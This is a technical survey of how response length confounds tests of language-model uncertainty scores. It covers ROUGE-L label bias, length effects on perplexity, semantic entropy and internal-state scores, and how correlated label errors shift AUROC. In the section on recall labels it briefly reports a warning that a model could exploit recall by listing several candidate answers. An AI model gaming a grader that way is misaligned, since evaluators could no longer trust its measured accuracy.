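# Response length as a confound in tests of language model uncertainty scores

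## How uncertainty scores are tested, and two ways length can mislead the test

Large language models sometimes generate text that is fluent but false. An uncertainty score is a number assigned to a model's response that is meant to be higher when the response is more likely to be wrong. With a good score, a developer could have a system decline to answer when the score is high, or pass the response to a second check. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 of them.

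Researchers cannot directly observe how uncertain a model is about a question, so they judge an uncertainty score by how well it separates right responses from wrong ones, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Response length can mislead this test in two ways. It can cause some responses to be wrongly marked as right or wrong. It can also be a real sign of error, in which case the score may look informative when it only reflects length. The literature often conflates these problems, although a study that resolves one may not address the other.

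### The usual test

The test needs questions with known answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several published scores, has a typical set-up. It put 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, 3,842 trivia questions and 4,150 reading-comprehension questions to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each question, the model generated one response at a low temperature, a setting that keeps the text close to the model's most probable wording. The researchers compared that response with the dataset's reference answer and gave it a correctness label, right or wrong. The model also generated ten more responses at a higher temperature for scores that need several samples.

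What remains is to ask how well the scores predict the labels. The usual summary is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but there is a simpler reading: AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Write *g* for the uncertainty score of a response and *h* for its label, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then

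$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right responses have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.9. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong response. The wrong response has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

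AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, prefer it partly for this reason. A model that states 70 percent confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. Some papers score confidence instead of uncertainty, which gives the same AUROC once the order of the scores is reversed.

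The formula compares pairs of responses from across the whole dataset, so a wrong 200-word response to a hard question is compared with a right three-word response to an easy one. Any difference between the two, including length, can help a score rank them correctly. The formula also takes the label *h* as given. If the label is wrong, AUROC is still a number between 0 and 1, and readers can't detect the error from that number alone.

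AUROC is still the standard measure. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 methods for detecting false responses, each method assigns one number to each response, and AUROC is the primary measure.

### Where the scores come from

A language model generates text one token at a time, and a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. Response length usually means the number of tokens in the response, though some studies count words or characters.

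The scores that require the least computation use the token probabilities of a single response. Sequence probability multiplies these probabilities, and a low product indicates uncertainty, while perplexity uses their average per token. Other scores sample several responses to the same question and measure how much they disagree. The best known of these, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and is high when the probability is spread over many groups. A third kind of score uses the model's attention weights (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) or the internal vectors it computes while producing an output.

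A trained probe also uses internal states, but it is a small classifier that researchers fit on labeled responses. Santilli and colleagues, for instance, fitted a logistic regression to the model's internal representation of the answer's last token. A probe can learn any pattern that predicts the training labels, including patterns in their errors. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is, or whether its answer is true.

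Response length itself can also serve as an uncertainty score. This length-only baseline takes almost no computing, so a method that needs ten extra responses per question should outperform it to justify the extra computation.

### Where the labels come from

People can mark the responses by hand, but that is slow, so most tests use automatic labels. An overlap label depends on whether the response shares enough words with the reference answer to meet a threshold. The most common version uses ROUGE-L F1, which is based on the longest word sequence that the two texts have in common. Published tests have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, often 0.5. A judge label comes from a second language model, which judges the response against the reference answer. Other measures compare the texts using learned vectors instead of shared words.

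Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tabulated how fourteen earlier papers tested their uncertainty scores. Eleven tested them on question answering. Nine used overlap labels, five used a model as judge (two of these used both), and only two used human marks. Much of what the field believes about its scores therefore depends on counting shared words. Judge labels have their own weakness, since the verdict can change with the prompt, the judging model, or just on a second run.

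### False measurement

A confound is a variable related to two quantities that makes them move together even if neither directly affects the other. Here, response length is the confound, and the two quantities are the uncertainty score and the correctness label. Length can be related to the label in two ways, through errors in the labeling or through errors in the model's responses.

The first way length can mislead the test is by causing mistakes in the label. *The Illusion of Progress* gives an example in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". The model responds with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication. A human reader would accept this, but the overlap label is "wrong". Eleven of the twelve words have no counterpart in the reference, so the ROUGE-L F1 is about 0.15, below the study's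 threshold of 0.3. If the model had written only "1813", the label would have been "right".

Uncertainty scores based on sequence probability tend to rise with length, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Such a score gives the twelve-word sentence a high uncertainty, and the sentence is also labeled "wrong". Ranking it above the responses labeled "right" therefore counts as a success in the AUROC calculation, even though the sentence is correct.

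Such cases can be common. When *The Illusion of Progress* tested Mistral on the Google questions without example answers, the overlap label marked 7.8 percent of the responses as right and a judge marked 39.0 percent. At least four in five of the responses that the judge accepted must therefore have failed the overlap test. With five short examples in the prompt, the gap narrowed to 20.9 against 35.8 percent, which is consistent with answer format causing much of it. Length may not explain the whole gap, since word counting can also reject a correct answer that uses a synonym, but the study found that length was the most frequent cause of errors in the overlap label.

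This is the false-measurement problem. The labels are wrong in a way that depends on length, so the reported AUROC is not the score's true AUROC. The dependence on length matters because random label errors pull every score's AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors correlated with a score can raise or lower its AUROC relative to those of other scores. Santilli and colleagues call the general case mutual bias. This report calls it shared length bias when the shared factor is length.

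### No added information

Now suppose that every label is right. In an invented example, a model is asked "What is 7 × 8?" and answers "56" in one line. It is then asked how many ways dominoes can cover a 3 × 10 board. It writes three pages, often using "wait" and "perhaps", and concludes with 560. The correct number is 571. The label comes from comparing these two numbers, so the length of the response can't affect it. The long response is wrong because the problem was hard, and hard problems produce both long responses and errors.

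A score that counts hedging words would rank this pair correctly, and its AUROC over many such pairs would be high and accurate. But a word count would also rank the pair correctly, so the score may be an indirect measure of length, which is the problem of no added information.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, comes closest to isolating this problem. Althoubi graded eight models by exact match, comparing a number or an option letter with the reference, so a correct answer was not penalized for being wordy. Length alone still reached an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics. The hedging count also looked strong, with an AUROC of 0.807 for one model on the problem set MATH-500. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

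Even with exact match, grading can make longer responses more likely to be marked wrong. In the multiple-choice tests, the grader marked responses wrong when it could not map them to an option, and for some models those responses were longer than average. A response that hits the token limit before reaching an answer is also very long, and it is marked wrong because it has no answer to match. On one set of competition problems, up to 11 percent of a model's responses hit the limit. But on MATH-500 the share was below 1 percent for every model, and length alone still scored between 0.838 and 0.929, so grading artifacts cannot explain much of those scores.

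The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Agnimo and colleagues used a dataset in which human annotators had marked every passage that the supplied documents did not support. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with at least one such passage rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any uncertainty score for that model on that task. One unsupported passage is enough for a response to receive the label, and a longer response has more places for one. Part of the pattern therefore follows from the label's definition, though this does not make the label false.

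Devic and colleagues argue that the length of a model's written reasoning is a useful uncertainty signal in its own right and should be a standard baseline. Someone who only wants to flag likely errors may not care whether a score of 0.85 comes from length. It matters when a paper presents a computationally intensive score as evidence of something more than length, and when researchers apply the score to another task. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found that length predicted false statements with an AUROC of 0.782 overall but only 0.449 on narrowly targeted questions, where all the responses were short. A score that only reflects length should also fail on such questions.

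Both problems can be present in one dataset. For Mistral's responses to the Google questions, again without examples in the prompt, *The Illusion of Progress* reports an AUROC for length alone of 0.934 under overlap labels and 0.634 under judge labels. Most of length's apparent predictive power disappeared with the better labels. If the judge is sound, what remained reflects a real relationship between length and correctness.

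### Which studies can settle which problem

To test for false measurement, a researcher can keep the responses and scores but replace the labels. If the AUROCs change substantially, the result depended on the original labels. The new labels must not have length-dependent errors too, so Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend adding tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer exactly. Better labels don't reveal whether a score adds no information beyond length, because a word count can predict accurate labels too.

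Researchers should at least check how often long responses are wrong, using labels they have reason to trust, and report the length-only baseline beside the new score. Althoubi recommends this for any new signal. A score with a lower AUROC than length can still improve on length alone when the two are combined, if it catches different errors. Devic and colleagues found that summing a model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning beat either one alone in 110 of 120 cases. In *HalluCXR*, by contrast, a model using length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding stated confidence and two features of the query raised it only to 0.858.

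Comparing responses of similar length is more direct, because length then has little effect on the ranking. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, matched right and wrong responses by length. The AUROC of length alone fell to between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, so length explains little of a score's performance on these samples. In *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura report that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of scores based on attention weights by up to 0.28. Matching works only over the range of lengths in which both right and wrong responses occur. It also offers limited protection against false labels. The label's bias is roughly constant within a narrow band of lengths, but the overlap label may mark almost all twelve-word responses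 wrong when the reference answer is one word.

Regression is an alternative to matching that uses all the responses. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fits a line that predicts the score from length, then subtracts the prediction and keeps the remainder as the corrected score. This serves much the same purpose as matching, but it also assumes that the line describes the relation between length and score well.

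A common check is to hold correctness fixed and test whether the score still correlates with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026), which proposes a confidence score read from the first token of the answer, uses this check. For Llama, holding correctness fixed shrank the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on one dataset but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another. A correlation near zero means the score is unlikely to be just a proxy for length, but it does not show how well the score finds errors among responses of equal length.

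All of these methods, including changing the labels, use whatever lengths the model happened to produce. *U-Space* (2026) notes that matching is still observational, and that two responses of equal length may differ in other ways that affect the score. An experiment can instead change only the length. *U-Space* keeps the question and answer fixed and lengthens the reasoning between them without adding anything that should alter the model's certainty, so any change in the score is due to length. Similarly, padding a correct answer and grading it again tests directly whether length distorts the label. These experiments cannot measure how often long responses are wrong in ordinary use.

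## How length enters the formulas for scores and for word-overlap labels

Scores and labels depend on response length in large part because of their formulas. The rest of this dependence comes from how a particular model writes, so researchers have to measure it.

### Adding and averaging over tokens

Let *L* be the number of tokens in a response *y* to a question *x*, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to token *i*, given the question and the earlier tokens. Sequence probability is

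$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i .$$

To get a score that rises with uncertainty, Santilli and colleagues reverse the sign of the product, while Vashurin and colleagues take its negative logarithm. Both scores rank responses identically, so they have the same AUROC. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of the terms −log *p*ᵢ, none of which is negative.

Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A 5-token response then has a sequence probability of 0.59, and a 20-token response has a sequence probability of 0.12. The longer response looks far more uncertain, even though each token has the same probability in both responses.

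Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_i\right).$$

In the example, perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, at both lengths.

Averaging works less well when the uncertainty is concentrated in one token. Suppose the model gives one token, say a year, a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. In a response of 3 tokens, perplexity is 1.50. If the same year appears in a sentence of 20 tokens, perplexity falls to 1.07, roughly what it would be if every token had a probability of 0.93. The year is as likely to be wrong as before, but averaging has reversed the length bias, so the longer response now looks more certain.

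A more general version of the example shows when each effect occurs. Let *k* of the *L* tokens be doubtful and contribute *a* each to the sum, and let the others contribute a smaller amount *b*. Then

$$-\log P = Lb + k(a-b), \qquad \log(\text{perplexity}) = b + \frac{k}{L}(a-b).$$

The summed score always grows with *L*, but slowly when *b* is small. With the probabilities above, about 120 confident tokens raise it as much as one doubtful token does. Perplexity can rise, fall or stay constant as *L* grows, because it depends on *k*/*L*, the share of tokens that are doubtful. It falls if the model puts the same doubtful word in a longer sentence, and it rises if long responses contain a larger share of doubtful tokens.

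Mean token entropy behaves in much the same way. It uses the model's whole distribution at each step, where perplexity uses only the probability of the token that the model chose:

$$\text{MTE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v),$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. A step at which two tokens are equally likely has an entropy of 0.69, and a step with only one possible token has an entropy of 0. One uncertain step again counts for less in a long response than in a short one.

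These problems predate the current scores. As Vashurin and colleagues recount, Kenton Murray and David Chiang described in 2018 how translation models often give long outputs disproportionately low probabilities. In 2021 Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales estimated entropy from several sampled outputs, a method that has versions with and without division by length. In 2024 Neha Gupta and colleagues compared summed and averaged scores for model cascades, in which a small model answers the easy queries and passes the rest to a larger one. They found that dividing by length can overcorrect and penalize short outputs, as in the example about the year.

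One way to address the problem is to score only the weakest part of the response. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on the pair of neighboring words with the lowest confidence, so that confident text elsewhere cannot dilute a short doubtful phrase. An older variant uses the single lowest token probability. But a minimum also depends on length, because a longer response has more places for a low value. If each token independently has a 2 percent chance of being doubtful, a 5-token response has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one doubtful token, and a 20-token response about 33 percent. Averaging over two words reduces the effect of one odd token, but a longer response still has more pairs.

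### Scores from several samples

To group sampled responses by meaning, semantic entropy relies on a second model, trained to decide whether one text implies another. Two responses go into the same group if each implies the other. The probability of a group *c* is the sum of the sequence probabilities of the distinct responses in it, and the score is the entropy over groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x).$$

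Length affects semantic entropy through the sequence probabilities. Suppose the samples contain two different answers, one of 5 tokens and one of 20, with a probability of 0.9 for every token. Their groups have probabilities of 0.59 and 0.12, which become 0.83 and 0.17 after rescaling to sum to one, so the entropy is 0.46. If both answers had the same length, each group would have a rescaled probability of 0.5 and the entropy would be 0.69. The model looks more certain in the first case only because one answer is longer. Length-normalized semantic entropy divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. This gives the two groups equal weight here, but it brings back the dilution that affects perplexity.

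Length can also raise semantic entropy. Two long responses can agree on the answer but differ in some detail, and then neither implies the other. Vashurin and colleagues add that the models researchers use to compare meanings were often trained mostly on short texts, so they are less reliable on long ones. Whenever two responses that agree are put in separate groups, the entropy rises.

### Internal states and attention weights

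Scores based on internal states don't multiply token probabilities, but they often summarize matrices that grow with the response. Dahlem and colleagues derive the consequences for several published scores, including LLM-Check, which measures how widely the model's internal vectors (one per token) spread. It averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix, where each eigenvalue gives the spread in one direction. The way LLM-Check centers the vectors adds log(*n* − 1) to the score for a text of *n* tokens. The sum of squared deviations of *n* similar vectors from their mean grows in proportion to *n* − 1, and the logarithm turns this factor into an added term. Between 5 and 50 tokens, the term rises from 1.39 to 3.89, even if the vectors are no more spread out.

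Effective rank, or eRank, which *The Illusion of Progress* adapts as a test for false responses, has a simpler dependence. It estimates how many directions the internal vectors occupy:

$$\text{eRank} = \exp\left(-\sum_{k} q_k \log q_k\right),$$

where *q*ₖ is the *k*-th eigenvalue's share of the total. Since *n* vectors can occupy at most *n* directions, a response of 5 tokens with one vector each cannot have an eRank above 5, whereas a response of 50 tokens can reach 50.

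Attention weights have a similar problem. In most text-generating models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and its weights add up to one. If the token at position *i* divides its attention evenly among these *i* positions, it gives itself a weight of 1/*i*. A score that averages these self-weights would then be 0.29 for a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 for one of 100. Real attention is uneven, but later tokens still divide theirs among more positions.

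Dividing by a function of length doesn't necessarily fix this, just as it doesn't for perplexity. In a sample of 900 benchmark responses, Dahlem and colleagues found that one eigenvalue feature from GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length. When they divided the feature by the square root of *n*, the correlation became −0.61. Among the scores they examined, they consider averages over output probabilities, such as perplexity and mean token entropy, the least affected by length, but they still recommend controlling for it.

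### Measured dependence

The most extensive measurements of this dependence come from Vashurin and colleagues. They randomly sampled 2,000 items from each of ten datasets: eight for translation into English, one of grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and one of news summaries (XSum). For each model and dataset, they fitted a straight line predicting the score from response length. They normalized both quantities, so the slopes are comparable between scores but do not give a change per token. A higher score in the table always means more uncertainty.

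| Score | Translation: range over 24 model–dataset pairs | GSM8K: Llama, Gemma | XSum: Llama, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (negative log) | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.42, 0.32 | 0.14, 0.05 |
| Perplexity | −0.18 to 0.00 | −0.11, −0.10 | −0.26, −0.30 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.10, −0.09 | −0.28, −0.32 |
| Negative log-probability, averaged over samples | 0.16 to 0.59 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.04, 0.04 |
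| The same, divided by length | −0.17 to 0.02 | 0.10, 0.09 | −0.03, −0.04 |
| Difference in wording between samples | −0.16 to 0.09 | 0.22, 0.28 | 0.03, 0.02 |

The summed scores rise with length on every dataset. Perplexity and mean token entropy fall, as their formulas imply if longer responses contain a smaller share of uncertain tokens. The last score in the table uses only the word overlap between samples, not probabilities. It depends little on length in summaries and moderately in mathematics, where long solutions may allow more variation in wording.

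A score that changes with length is not necessarily biased, because longer responses may really be worse. On GSM8K, accuracy fell with length, so a good uncertainty score should rise, but perplexity and mean token entropy fell. In translation, quality depended less on length, with no slope steeper than 0.18 in either direction. That is too flat to account for most of the slopes for sequence probability. The slopes for perplexity are no steeper than those for quality, so it is less clear from the translation results whether perplexity's dependence on length is a bias.

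Santilli and colleagues measured how eight uncertainty scores vary with response length in short question answering. They used Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two quantities. Several scores correlated significantly with length, some positively and some negatively, whether they counted tokens or characters. Rank correlation suits this purpose well because AUROC also depends only on order. A linear correlation can change when a researcher replaces sequence probability with its logarithm, but the AUROC stays the same.

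*The Illusion of Progress* reports Pearson correlations, which do measure straight-line association, for its two question-answering models:

| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | −0.19 | 0.31 |

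Eigenscore, which measures how much the internal representations of several sampled responses differ, has the strongest relationship with length overall. A linear fit on length accounts for about 68 percent of its variation for Llama and 80 percent for Mistral. The remaining variation could still help to find errors, but a study that reports only Eigenscore's AUROC can't show how much of the score's performance comes from that variation.

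Perplexity has a strong positive correlation with response length for Llama and a negative one for Mistral. Both are possible because perplexity depends on the share of tokens the model is unsure of. Llama may write longer responses mainly when it is unsure throughout, while Mistral may add confident filler around a doubtful answer, but *The Illusion of Progress* did not test this explanation. The positive correlation for Llama also contrasts with the negative slopes that Vashurin and colleagues found for a model of the same family. They used the base version of Llama on longer tasks, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* used a version trained to follow instructions and asked it for brief answers. The direction of the bias in one study therefore may not hold for another model or task.

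LogDet, the covariance score from LLM-Check, also shows why the formula alone is an unreliable guide to how a score changes with length. Its log(*n* − 1) term should make it rise with length, but its correlation with length is weak for both models and slightly negative for Llama, so other changes in the internal vectors can evidently outweigh the term. The correlations are also reported without a dataset or prompt setting, so they are better evidence that scores can depend strongly on length than of how strongly they usually do.

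### Why overlap labels reject long answers

ROUGE-L F1 starts from the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the response and the reference, not necessarily side by side. Let this sequence have *l* words, the response *n* words and the reference *m* words. Precision is *l*/*n*, the share of the response that the sequence covers, and recall is *l*/*m*, the share of the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

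$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{l}{n} \cdot \frac{l}{m}}{\frac{l}{n} + \frac{l}{m}} = \frac{2l}{m+n}.$$

If the response contains the reference in full, then *l* = *m*, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{m+n}.$$

The response length *n* appears only in the denominator, so every word beyond the reference lowers the result, even if it is true. For a threshold *t*, the response is labeled "right" only if *n* is at most *m*(2/*t* − 1). The table gives the longest response that can pass, counting a result equal to the threshold as right.

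| Words in the reference | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 38 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 95 | 28 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 190 | 56 | 30 | 10 |

With a one-word reference, a correct response fails a threshold of 0.3 if it has more than 5 words, and a threshold of 0.5 if it has more than 3. This is why the twelve-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* failed.

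These limits apply to any response, because the shared sequence cannot be longer than the reference. A response above the limit is always labeled "wrong", regardless of its content. *The Illusion of Progress* found that Mistral's responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, and the formula makes this almost unavoidable. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words, and a 75-word response can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 14 words. Questions about names and dates rarely have references that long.

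The same limits apply to ROUGE-1 F1 and the F1 measure from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, which count shared words in any order. In the formula, *l* becomes the number of shared words, which again cannot exceed *m*. Santilli and colleagues note that the 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy used the SQuAD measure with a threshold of 0.3.

They also explain how the mismatch arose. Researchers first used these measures on systems trained on the dataset being tested, which had learned to answer in the same form as the references. A general-purpose model has had no such training. Santilli and colleagues asked their model for "a single brief but complete sentence", and complete sentences usually have more than three words. Example answers in the prompt help, but the formula still depends on length.

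### Why no threshold solves the problem

A lower threshold accepts more long answers, but it also accepts more short wrong ones. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about the number of episodes in a television season. The reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". The two share one word out of two, so the F1 is 0.5, enough to pass at the common thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. If the model had written "There are 23 episodes in season 14", the F1 would have been 0.22 and the label "wrong". Length therefore affects the labels of wrong answers too, and short ones are more likely to pass.

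No threshold can label both examples correctly. Accepting the correct sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* requires a threshold of 0.15 or lower, while rejecting "23 episodes" requires one above 0.5. A researcher can only choose which kind of mistake to make more often.

Santilli and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones and found that agreement for ROUGE-L F1 changed sharply with the threshold. A badly chosen threshold gave nearly every response the same label. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the responses were, so a threshold that worked in one paper may not suit another model, even on the same questions.

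Fixed thresholds are still used. For four of their datasets, Qiao and colleagues count a response as right if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.5 for any of the references. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.374 for Llama-2-7B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong responses tended to look more certain than right ones. The lowest token probability had an AUROC of 0.761 on the same responses.

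Length could produce this pattern. Long responses tend to be labeled incorrect, and as length increases, perplexity often falls while a score based on the lowest token probability tends to rise. But the lowest token probability would also outperform perplexity if real errors were confined to a few words, and the comparison does not show which explanation is right. On 899 human-labeled responses from the RAGTruth dataset, the lowest token probability lost its advantage, with an AUROC of 0.428 against 0.473 for perplexity. However, those responses included summaries and descriptions of data, so the labels were not the only difference.

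### Recall and embedding-based labels

The formula for ROUGE-L recall, *l*/*m*, does not contain *n*. The sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* has a recall of 1 because it includes the whole reference, "1813". In the study by Santilli and colleagues, recall with a threshold of 1 agreed with human raters better than the other overlap labels did, but less well than judge labels did.

However, recall does not penalize extra answers. A response of "1811, 1812, 1813 or 1814" also has a recall of 1. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several answers. A wrong response can also get full recall by accident. If the question is who wrote *Wuthering Heights* and the reference is "Emily Brontë", the response "Charlotte Brontë, the elder sister of Emily Brontë" is wrong but has a recall of 1 because it contains the whole reference.

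Santilli and colleagues describe recall as independent of response length. Length does not appear in the formula, but it can still affect the labels. Adding words to a response can lengthen the sequence it shares with the reference but never shorten it, so recall can only stay the same or rise. Long wrong responses therefore have more chances to be labeled correct. If this happens often, recall labels are biased in the opposite direction from F1 labels.

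Embedding-based labels, which compare learned vectors, can also depend on length. BERTScore, a common example, computes precision by finding the most similar reference token for each response token and averaging the similarities. It computes recall by matching each reference token to the response in the same way, then combines the two into an F1. Extra words lower precision unless they resemble something in the reference.

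BERTScore penalizes length less than ROUGE-L does, because unrelated words usually have some similarity. In an idealized example, the reference is a single token, the response contains that token, and every other token in the response has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The F1 is 0.85 for a response of 3 tokens and 0.78 for one of 12, and it approaches 0.75 as the response grows. At the threshold of 0.8 that Santilli and colleagues used for BERTScore, only the 3-token response counts as correct. SentenceBERT, another similarity measure, represents each whole text by one vector. Its dependence on length has no such simple formula, because the change in the vector depends on the added content.

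Santilli and colleagues plotted several labeling measures against response length, using only responses on which all four human raters agreed. ROUGE-L F1 gave higher scores to short responses, and the embedding-based measures had similar problems. Only the two judge methods separated right from wrong responses with no visible dependence on length. One was a large language model with a grading prompt, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree. All the responses came from one model instructed to write a single sentence, so the plots do not show whether length would affect the judges on much longer responses.

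## What a shared length bias does to AUROC

Label errors that are unrelated to a score pull its AUROC toward 0.5, while errors that depend on length, as the score does, can raise or lower it. In an appendix, Santilli and colleagues fully prove the first claim and give a looser argument for the second.

### Label errors unrelated to the score

Let *h* now be the true label of a response and *ĥ* the automatic one. Write *A* for the true AUROC, which uses *h*, and *Â* for the measured one:

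$$\hat{A} = P(g_i < g_j \mid \hat{h}_i = 1,\ \hat{h}_j = 0).$$

Every pair in this calculation has one response labeled right and one labeled wrong. Either label may be mistaken, so there are four kinds of pair. Let *p*₁ be the share of responses labeled right that really are right, and *p*₀ the share of responses labeled wrong that really are wrong. The proof multiplies the frequency of each kind of pair by the chance that the score gives the response labeled wrong the higher uncertainty.

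| Response labeled right is really | Response labeled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the score agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | *p*₁*p*₀ | *A* |
| right | right | *p*₁(1 − *p*₀) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − *p*₁)*p*₀ | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₀) | 1 − *A* |

The last column assumes that labeling errors are independent of the score given the truth. Among truly right responses, the mislabeled ones then have the same distribution of scores as the others, and the same holds among truly wrong responses. So if two right responses have different labels, either is equally likely to have the higher score. In the bottom row, both labels are mistaken, so the response labeled right is truly wrong and the one labeled wrong is truly right.

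Adding up the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

$$\hat{A} - 0.5 = \big[p_1p_0 - (1-p_1)(1-p_0)\big](A - 0.5) = (p_1 + p_0 - 1)(A - 0.5).$$

The factor *p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1 depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every score that meets the assumption. With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₀ = 0.7, it is 0.6. A true AUROC of 0.85 then becomes a measured AUROC of 0.71, and 0.75 becomes 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, which makes it harder to detect in a small sample, but the better score still has the higher measured AUROC on average.

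The order survives as long as *p*₁ + *p*₀ is greater than 1. Because 1 − *p*₀ is the share of responses labeled wrong that are really right, this only requires that responses labeled right are right more often than responses labeled wrong. If the sum is exactly 1, the labels are useless and every score has a measured AUROC of 0.5. If the sum is below 1, the order reverses.

Label errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty score bias the measured AUROC toward 0.5, unless the score is at chance level, but they don't change the ranking of uncertainty methods. Santilli and colleagues show this bias in their appendix, although their main text describes the measured AUROC as "unbiased" in this case.

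Their names for *p*₁ and *p*₀, the true positive rate and true negative rate (TPR and TNR), can also mislead. Those terms normally mean the share of right responses that are labeled right and the share of wrong responses that are labeled wrong. But *p*₁ and *p*₀ are predictive values, which also depend on the share of responses that are right. For example, a label might err on 10 percent of right responses and 10 percent of wrong ones. If half the responses are right, both predictive values are 0.9 and the factor is 0.8. If only a tenth are right, *p*₁ falls to 0.5, *p*₀ rises to 0.99, and the factor is 0.49. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.82 on the easier dataset and 0.70 on the harder one, although the label's error rates are the same on both. Putting the usual rates into the formula would give 0.82 both times.

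The result is older than the literature on language models. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derived the same equation while studying how to train classifiers on mislabeled data. They write α for 1 − *p*₁ and β for 1 − *p*₀:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corr}} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}.$$

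AUROC on the bad labels rises in a straight line with AUROC on the good ones, so whatever maximizes the first also maximizes the second. In one test, 20 percent of the positive and 40 percent of the negative training labels in a spam dataset were flipped, and AUROC on clean test data fell only from 0.975 to 0.951. Given enough data, a probe trained on a language model's internal states should be similarly robust if the errors in its training labels are unrelated to those states.

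Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a special case in which every label has the same probability *p* of being flipped:

$$\hat{A} = A(1 - 2p) + p.$$

This agrees with the general formula when right and wrong responses are equally common, which they assume. They apply it to judge labels, since a judge's verdict can vary from run to run, and recommend averaging the AUROCs computed from several judges' labels. Averaging makes the estimate more stable but does not reduce the shrinkage, because each AUROC has already shrunk. Taking a majority vote on the labels can reduce it. If three judges each err independently on 10 percent of a balanced dataset, their majority errs on 2.8 percent. A true AUROC of 0.85 would then be measured as 0.83 with the voted labels, compared with 0.78 from averaging the three AUROCs. The vote would help less if the judges made the same mistakes.

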